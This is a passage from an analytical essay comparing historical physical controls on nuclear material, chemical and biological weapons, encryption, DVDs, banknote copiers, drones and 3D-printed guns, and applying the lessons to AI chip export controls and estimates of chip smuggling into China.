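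These problems have occurred at real plants. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Lyman reports that the operator resisted opening its equipment to look for it until an outside group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. At the reprocessing plant on the same site, 206 kg was unaccounted for by 2003, though Japan later explained all but 59 kg of it as waste and radioactive decay. At Britain's Thorp plant, a leak of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months. The plant's accountants found the first sign of the leak before any safety alarm detected it.

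There is no sign that any of this plutonium went into a weapon, but the accounts were not precise enough to prove that none did. People who trust Japan do so at least partly for other reasons, such as its alliance with the United States and its membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Japanese government answers, according to CNIC's *Data*, that seals and surveillance supplement accounting. This is a fair point, and the 6% figure does not reflect them. In 2018 the IAEA had 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place, according to the American Nuclear Society. A broken seal can reveal that somebody has opened a tank even if they took too little to measure. But Kuperman and colleagues object that a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves and pumps that seals and cameras cannot cover many parts of it.

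Cameras also can't monitor a plant that the IAEA doesn't know about. After finding undeclared material and activities in several countries, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept the protocol must provide more information and let inspectors into suspect sites at short notice. For 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states but could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the agency's own summary. For most of the others, it could confirm peaceful use only for some or all of the material the state had declared.

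Wood and colleagues stress that safeguards are meant to detect a state's attempt to build weapons early enough for other governments to intervene, rather than to prevent the attempt. The agency lists deterrence through the risk of early detection among its objectives, but admits that nobody can really measure this effect. Inspectors therefore depend on politics both for the agreement that lets them in and for the response to what they find.

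### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating until someone enters the right code. American laboratories developed these locks because the United States had placed weapons with its European allies and had very little control over them. At one German airfield, inspectors found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by a single young American with a rifle. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks, because he feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that somebody unbalanced might fire one. He ordered the locks in June 1962.

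Early locks on nuclear weapons were simple combination locks, which a skilled person might have bypassed. Engineers later buried the locks deep inside the weapon and designed them to disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt at tampering. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has collected the public record, notes in a lecture that the locks then protected against terrorists, enemy troops, allies and rogue American officers.

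A coded lock on a weapon is about as close to pure physical control as anything in the nuclear world, because it works regardless of what the person holding the weapon wants. But it cannot stop a president who orders an attack, or anyone else who has the code. It also doesn't prevent another country from building its own bomb, and someone who steals a locked weapon still has the fissile material inside it.

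The locks also depend on people who are willing to install and use them. American commanders resisted them at first, fearing that a lock would delay a legitimate launch. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no locks. So for more than a decade after Kennedy's order, security depended in good part on loyal troops and allied restraint. According to a popular story, the code at American missile silos was eight zeros. In a message titled *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin objects that this confuses the locks on warheads with separate controls on launching missiles. Even so, a launch control with that code would provide little protection.

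The United States could fit these locks because it owned the weapons, and it could not have fitted them to Soviet ones. Anyone proposing similar locks for AI chips will have to consider who makes the chips.

### Nine states instead of 25

In March 1963 Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. This comparison is encouraging but a weak measure of what controls achieved, because Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avert, and nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without controls. States have started or considered roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

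The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return they were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that already had weapons promised to work towards disarmament.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined but never fully accepted safeguards, and in 2003 it announced that it was leaving. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes several routes to the bomb and notes that traditional safeguards cover only one, in which a member of the treaty diverts material from plants it has declared. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took that route. Safeguards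 may well have deterred states from trying it, or the other routes may have been more attractive.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons program shows how much can depend on one employee. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. Wood and colleagues recount that he copied centrifuge designs there after India's nuclear explosion, took them home, and used his European contacts to build the plant that made the material for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran and Libya bought them, while Iraq turned him down because it suspected a trap. Fences and inspectors at Urenco's plants would have made little difference, because Khan already had access and took knowledge. Export controls might have done more to stop the parts, but his network existed to evade them.

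Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up Libya's programme, and most of the equipment went to America. South Africa went further than any other country. It enriched its own uranium and built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. Physical control did not stop South Africa from building weapons or make it disarm. The white minority government disarmed when the Cold War was ending, the fighting on the country's borders had died down, and it was about to give up power. Inspectors later checked the records, which helped convince other countries that the bombs were gone.

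### How much did physical control achieve alone?

Experts have disagreed about this since 1945. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins describes the dispute as one between restricting the supply of technology and influencing the demand for weapons.

Kemp argues that nuclear weapons have spread so little mainly because demand for them is low. His *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and concludes that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In an interview with MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Yet most of the countries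 that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp attributes their restraint mainly to their economic and security ties to countries such as the United States, along with the treaty and a general disapproval of nuclear weapons. A country that expects a powerful ally to defend it has less need for its own bomb, and more to lose if it angers that ally.

This is strong evidence about countries that could have built a bomb and chose not to, but weaker evidence about countries that wanted one and struggled. Iraq's centrifuge programme floundered until several German engineers helped it. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987 but did not test its first complete set of 164 connected machines until 2006, and a negotiated suspension accounts for only a couple of those nineteen years. That is surprisingly slow if the technology is within almost every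 country's reach. Kemp attributes the slow progress, at least in Libya and possibly in Iraq, to governments that were bad at running research programmes. But he accepts that technical barriers make such weaknesses worse, so controls probably do delay badly organised states.

Kuperman and colleagues also think that the present controls are weak, but they conclude instead that if inspectors cannot keep track of plutonium in a large plant, countries should stop building such plants. In a press release from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (2014), Kuperman called for a freeze on the expansion of spent-fuel recycling. This is still physical control, but it keeps the dangerous material from existing, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted to keep it out of national hands. It works well for plutonium, which few power stations need, but less well for enrichment, because most power stations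 need enriched uranium and centrifuges are the cheapest way to make it.

Controls on supply affect demand, too. A country that would want a bomb only if its neighbour had one needs evidence that the neighbour has none, and inspectors can provide it. Safeguards may therefore reduce demand even if they never catch a violator. But controls can also increase demand. According to Wood and colleagues, many states resent a system that lets some countries keep weapons and denies the technology to others. The governments of Pakistan and Iran won popular support for their centrifuges partly because outsiders were trying to take them away.

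Inspection also cannot make rivals want an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for designing limits on AI, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Force can make inspection harder. The IAEA had to suspend all its work in Iran after the attacks on Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025, and by November it had not regained full access (IAEA, 2025).

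Physical control probably deserves most credit for the first 25 years or so, when making fissile material took an industrial effort that only a few countries could manage. That gave governments time to build alliances and negotiate a treaty before many others could make a bomb. Since the 1970s, it has probably deserved much less credit for well-organised states, which have mostly gone without nuclear weapons by choice. It still matters a great deal for terrorist groups, since alliances and treaties don't restrain them and they have no enrichment plants of their own. Keeping the bomb from them depends largely on guarding the material that states have already made.

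## Why has physical control worked less well for chemicals, germs and software?

Chemical weapons, germs and software don't require any ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium or plutonium. Factories make many chemical weapon ingredients for ordinary customers, germs reproduce by themselves, and anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. Governments have tried to control all three anyway. Treaty members have destroyed every chemical arsenal they declared, but almost nobody bought a telephone chip meant to help control software.

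### Chemical weapons and ordinary factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. It requires members to destroy their chemical weapons and forbids them to make more, as Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains. Industry uses so many toxic chemicals that the negotiators had to define a weapon by its purpose. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose.

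Inspectors can't observe a purpose, so the negotiators also drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with different rules for each:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may keep at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts.
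- Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200.

Before the pandemic, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made about 240 visits a year to the roughly 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection. At that rate, they would visit the average plant about once in twenty years, though they went to plants with the most dangerous chemicals far more often. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

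The main achievement of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the destruction of old weapons, which is physical control in the most literal sense. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, and the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. But the owners gave up these weapons voluntarily, and chemical weapons had already lost much of their appeal for modern armies, because soldiers have masks and generals dislike weapons that depend on the wind.

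The declared stockpiles may not be the only ones. Four countries were still outside the treaty in 2023, and according to a SpaceWar news report, some states probably keep secret reserves. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, somebody tried to kill a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents that were not on the treaty's schedules. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denies it. The treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year after the attack.

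Syria is the main case of other countries using the threat of force to make a government disarm. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped negotiate a deal for Syria to join the treaty and give up its weapons instead. Within a year, ships had carried away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat probably achieved more in a few weeks than years of diplomacy had, but disarmament also required a treaty for Syria to join and inspectors to supervise the removal.

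But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that its forces used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. The OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43. Chlorine isn't on any of the schedules because waterworks and factories everywhere need it, so no list of restricted substances could have kept it from the government. The United States launched missile strikes after both attacks, but Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation. Inspectors did not have a cooperative government to work with until after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024.

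### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga school, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). It summarises *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study that included interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

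The cult Aum Shinrikyo easily bought the equipment and materials it needed for chemical weapons, because they were on the open market and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. It mainly lacked skill, though Danzig and colleagues judged that its chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo subway attack suggested. Danzig called the police investigation of the cult "remarkably lax", yet occasional police interventions frightened its leaders into suspending their weapons programmes several times. Ordinary policing seems to have hindered the cult more than any restriction on materials.

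Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use germs harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars and a biologist in charge, but the biologist had trained with viruses and the cult was trying to use bacteria. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the political scientist Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same study, stresses tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from books. Danzig said that a trained person can more or less follow a recipe for chemicals but needs a feel for bacteria.

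Bleek thinks the most likely reason Aum's biological attacks failed is that the cult never had a dangerous strain, though he expects it would have failed at later steps anyway. The common account, that Aum got the materials and lacked only the skill to use them, fits its chemicals better than its germs. The cult lacked a dangerous strain partly because it avoided the official collections that supply microbes to laboratories, apparently for fear that investigators would trace the purchase. If so, mere record-keeping at legitimate suppliers did some good by deterring the cult from the easiest source.

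According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), the attacks led several prominent Americans to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. This hasn't happened in thirty years. The terrorism analyst Bergen (2026) suggests that American officials who feared such an attack by al-Qaeda after 2001 would have been more sceptical if they had known the history better. That may be right about the past, but Bleek attributes Aum's failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be more competent.

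### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused country or one of its allies may well have a veto.

Politics accounts for much of this. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections throughout the Cold War. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use, and was willing to accept a ban it could not check. The treaty's members later spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the American government rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

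The IAEA's method of comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it also doesn't work for germs, because a laboratory can breed a large stock from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, point out that nuclear work is large enough to see from a satellite, whereas a few people in a small laboratory could work on germ weapons. They think that preventing such work would take monitoring on the scale of a surveillance state. They add that governments have failed for decades to stop the drug trade, which is much bigger and presumably easier to detect. They argue for decentralised alternatives to surveillance, which gives them some reason to stress the difficulty, but the drug trade is a good comparison.

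The Soviet Union began violating the ban almost at once. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines but carried out much of the country's secret research on germ weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, said it had more than 30,000 people and about 40 sites. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could easily have convinced them otherwise.

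Even a fatal accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some foreign scientists found this plausible. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain. Western governments got their first detailed account of Biopreparat from him rather than from satellites or a treaty.

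Inspections can still be useful against germ weapons, particularly large programmes. Biopreparat operated on an industrial scale, and when British and American experts visited several of its sites in 1991, they came away suspicious despite their hosts' efforts to hide the work. Regular inspections might well have made a programme of that size hard to conceal. They would be much less likely to find a dozen people working in a rented building. Against groups like that, the world has relied on the fact that few people want to spread disease and few of those people know how.

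### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Controls on software have to restrict something that people can send abroad in seconds. For most of the 1990s, the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is a number that unlocks an encrypted message, and an eavesdropper can look for it by trying every possible number. There are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work and adds almost nothing to the user's, so a 128-bit key takes $2^{88}$ times as long to find.

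In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations. Anyone who wanted real security therefore needed stronger encryption, which was not hard to get. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Export rules covered software but not books, so PGP's supporters later printed its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

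Because of the controls, companies that wanted to sell one product everywhere often weakened its encryption for everyone, so for several years American intelligence could presumably read a good deal of traffic that it would otherwise have lost. But the people most affected were ordinary customers who used whatever encryption came with their software, since spies and careful criminals could get PGP. Online shopping also made strong encryption a commercial necessity, and in January 2000 the government let companies export ordinary retail products with keys of any length to most countries. Some of the damage remained in 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

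In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones, to allow strong encryption while keeping the government able to listen. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could combine the two halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the chip at the other end would not decrypt the call without a valid block.

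In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way round this. The receiving chip checked whether a block was valid using a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random block had a one in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) chance of passing. A modified device could try random blocks until one worked, which would take about 42 minutes on average with the hardware Blaze tested. The callers could then use the government's own strong encryption with a block that was useless to the police.

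Forty-two minutes is a long wait for a telephone call, and the designers could have fixed the flaw with a 32-bit checksum, which would have raised the average wait to about five years. Clipper's political problems were harder to fix. Most Americans disliked the idea when pollsters described it, foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap, and criminals could buy other encryption. Banning all other encryption might have solved the last problem, but would have met even more opposition. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

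### Copy protection on DVDs

Film companies had more control over DVDs than the American government had over encryption, because they made the discs and licensed the players. From 1996 they encrypted DVDs so that only a licensed player could unlock them. But a player has to unlock a film to show it, so every customer who bought a player also got a key. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only online released a program that removed the protection. It helped that the makers of one licensed software player had hidden its key badly.

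Other programmers soon showed that the leak had hardly been necessary, because an ordinary home computer could find a disc's key. The system used 40-bit keys, partly because of American export rules, and a design flaw made them weaker still. The companies could stop using a leaked key on new discs, but they could not change the discs they had already sold. Lawsuits against people who published the program did little to stop its spread.

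Breaking the system took some expertise, but using the resulting program took almost none. This is probably the most important difference between software and nuclear material, because a thief who steals enough plutonium for a bomb does not give plutonium to everyone else. The film companies could tolerate the breach because they went on selling DVDs profitably for years to people who found buying easier than copying, but the failure of a lock meant to prevent mass killing would do far more harm.

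### Banknotes, drones and printed guns

Some locks on devices work. Many copiers, scanners and image-editing programs will not copy banknotes. When they detect a digital watermark in a note's artwork, they stop and alert the user, according to Currency News. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group began developing the system in 2000, and several leading manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. The group has only 36 members, all central banks or banknote printers, so few organisations have to agree on a design.

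The system appears to work fairly well. The CBCDG reports that counterfeiting remains low overall, but this is the operators' own account, and counterfeiting is also low because paper, holograms and raised ink are hard to imitate even with an unrestricted copier. A determined forger can use older equipment or different software. But the main worry was the casual forger with a home printer, who may well give up the first time a device blocks the copy. Central banks can also withdraw a design that people have learned to copy, which isn't possible with a formula or a film.

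Drones had a similar lock for about a decade. Those made by DJI, the largest manufacturer, compared their satellite position with a map of forbidden areas and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). On 13 January 2025, DJI turned these no-fly zones in the United States into warning zones based on official data, after a similar change in Europe the year before (DJI, 2025). According to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025), pilots can now bypass the warning. DJI says it always meant the system to educate pilots and has not removed it, since the warnings remain.

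The lock still worked when DJI removed it. DJI had installed it by choice, American law did not require it, and the company decided that pilots should be responsible for where they fly. The timing was unfortunate because a DJI drone had collided with a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles a few days earlier, though the change can't have caused that accident. When a control like this depends on a company's willingness to keep it, the company can remove it with a software update.

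American states are now trying to restrict 3D printers, which can make gun parts from digital designs. New York passed the first such law in May 2026. Printers that can make gun parts start at about $200. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) reports that police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, although nobody knows how many came from printers. Law enforcement officials think kits of ready-made parts are a far more common source, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026).

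New York's law does not yet require anyone to change a printer. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives the state 90 days to convene a group of experts, the experts a year to recommend standards, and officials nine months to write rules. The sales ban, set out in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE* (Public.Law), begins a year after that. These periods total about three years, so the ban is unlikely to apply before 2029. If the experts decide the prevention technology isn't feasible, officials don't have to write any rules.

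California's law is even more tentative. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026), but it has no practical effect unless ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard for the blocking technology and the state then finds it feasible (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026). If no standard exists by July 2029, the state may stop looking for one. Colorado's new law takes a simpler approach, punishing people who knowingly print guns without regulating the printers (Thubron, *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*).

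The technical obstacle is that gun parts carry no watermark, so the software would have to recognise them by shape. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, objects that gun parts often have the same shape as parts of harmless things. A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb that the method is mature. But because gun parts are so rare, even a very good detector could block far more harmless objects than gun parts. Suppose, for illustration, that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the detector catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would block 99 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99% of the jobs it blocked would be false alarms. To get fewer complaints, printer makers would have to make the detector less strict, and it would then miss more gun parts.

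There are also already more than 3 million printers worldwide, according to Lieb. Bill Decker, who chairs the printing industry's association, supports the legislation but doesn't expect it to work, because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The laws might still stop some impulsive teenagers, much as the lock in a copier stops a casual forger. But a teenager who gets past a printer's lock has a working gun rather than the poor imitation of a banknote that a copier would produce.

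### When has physical control worked?

The table below compares the four kinds of technology. The entries are rough judgements, and "tolerance of a single failure" means how well the world could withstand one breach of the control.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity** | High for fissile material | Low for most ingredients | Low for equipment, higher for dangerous strains | Almost none |
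| **Visibility** | High for reactors, low for small centrifuge plants | Moderate for large plants, low for small ones | Low, except for very large programmes | Very low |
| **Ease of copying** | Low, as every bomb needs more material | Low, as somebody has to make each batch | High, as germs reproduce | Very high |
| **Civilian demand** | Mostly from power stations | Very high | Very high, especially in medicine | Nearly universal |
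| **Number of capable actors** | Nine states with weapons, many more that could build them | Many states and a few groups | Many states, few if any groups so far | Anyone with a copy |
| **Tolerance of a single failure** | Very low | Moderate for a small attack | Potentially very low, if the disease spreads | High for a copied film, low for a dangerous program |

Fissile material and banknotes have little in common, but the controls on them suggest similar conditions for success. Physical control seems to have worked best where most of these were true:

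- the harmful act depended on something that a few organisations supplied, and those organisations had their own reasons to cooperate;
- an inspector or a device could tell harmful use from innocent use without much effort;
- honest users lost little, so they did not campaign against the control or look for ways round it;
- one breach did not give everyone else the same ability;
- most of those who could have got round the control did not badly want to.

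The chemical treaty met the second condition for sarin but not for chlorine, and the last condition for most governments but not for Syria's. Encryption controls met almost none of the conditions. AI is a mixed case, because the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers while a model's weights are as easy to copy as any other file.

Four broad cases and a handful of devices are too few to test these five conditions, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcomes are known. In the nuclear case, material was scarce, but there were also powerful alliances and a strong taboo, so the history can't show how well scarcity would have worked without them. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same case. The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, found that people cited Aum both as evidence that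 the threat was serious and as evidence that it was exaggerated.

The famous cases also overrepresent failures. Clipper became well known because it failed in public, while most people have never heard of the banknote system because it rarely troubles them. Histories of arms control seldom mention weapons that countries dropped before building them in quantity, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radioactive dust as a weapon even though no treaty banned it.

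Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding violations. By 1985, the Soviet Union had been running Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, for about ten years. Someone drawing up this table then might still have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because it had over a hundred members and no proven violator.

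## Can AI be controlled by controlling who gets the chips?

Chips are easier to keep from someone than anything else that goes into an advanced AI system. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for treating compute as a chokepoint. They compare compute to uranium and point out that governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and that very few companies can make the chips.

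Detection is possible because training a leading model takes so much hardware. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, data-centre GPUs made by the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs permits and a large power connection. Exclusion works because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and can unplug it if necessary. Two people also can't use the same computing power at once, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm. An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, but can't measure a research team's knowledge this way.

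The fourth property probably matters most. The supply chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips and, according to figures from 2023, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Other companies build the processors into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres and rent out. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

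Chips meet one of the conditions under which physical control has worked before, scarcity, but do rather badly on the rest. Few companies supply them, but those companies earn money from the sales that governments want to stop. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium in an undeclared building knows that something is wrong, but finding GPUs isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because thousands of ordinary businesses buy them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that spotting a data centre doesn't reveal which programs run inside it. The buyers targeted by the controls also want the chips very much. If they smuggled in enough of them, they could train a model in a few months, and any number of people could then copy it.

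### Export controls since 2022

The United States has used this chokepoint mainly against China. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and the most advanced equipment for making them, and a year later it tightened the rules. It exempted consumer chips, such as those for gaming, but Sastry and colleagues warn that these may become powerful enough for the uses the ban was meant to prevent. In December 2024 the government extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing tools.

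Much of this equipment never passes through the United States. American officials claim authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American designs, software or machines. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the 2024 version extends to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip, which is virtually all of them. The rule still depends on the Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese governments tolerating it, so chip controls rely on alliances about as heavily as nuclear controls did.

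Export controls also depend on the American government continuing to want them, and its policy has changed several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which McGuire describes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* as more powerful than any AI chip previously approved for sale there. The government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China.

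RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports, citing House committee records, that the government licensed 879,868 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026. RadarOnline is a gossip site, and a licence doesn't prove delivery. But if the number is roughly right, the government licensed more chips in six months than smugglers had probably moved in two years.

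### How many chips do smugglers get through?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most careful public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of all AI compute in China, and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

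Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. This second method gave about 700,000.

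The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators find. If they have found 10% of it, the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as if they have found 80%. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, which it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Some of the same cases also appear in both methods, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

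Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, estimated the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from the CNAS study, so the three estimates are not independent.

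Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records as well as trade data and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the problem.

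The largest prosecution so far concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro. The US Justice Department accuses them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company and a network of brokers. In the indictment, prosecutors traced only $510 million worth to China, all of it in April and May 2025, and the case had not been proven in court when Epoch AI wrote about it. Another company, Megaspeed of Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia counted the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, which says it obeys the export laws and will cooperate.

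Evasion also happens further up the supply chain. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from TSMC in violation of the controls. By the newsletter's figures, Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024, so the dies were enough for years of production. The argument that concentrated manufacturing makes the controls easier to enforce depends on TSMC, but enforcement still requires TSMC to know who its customers are.

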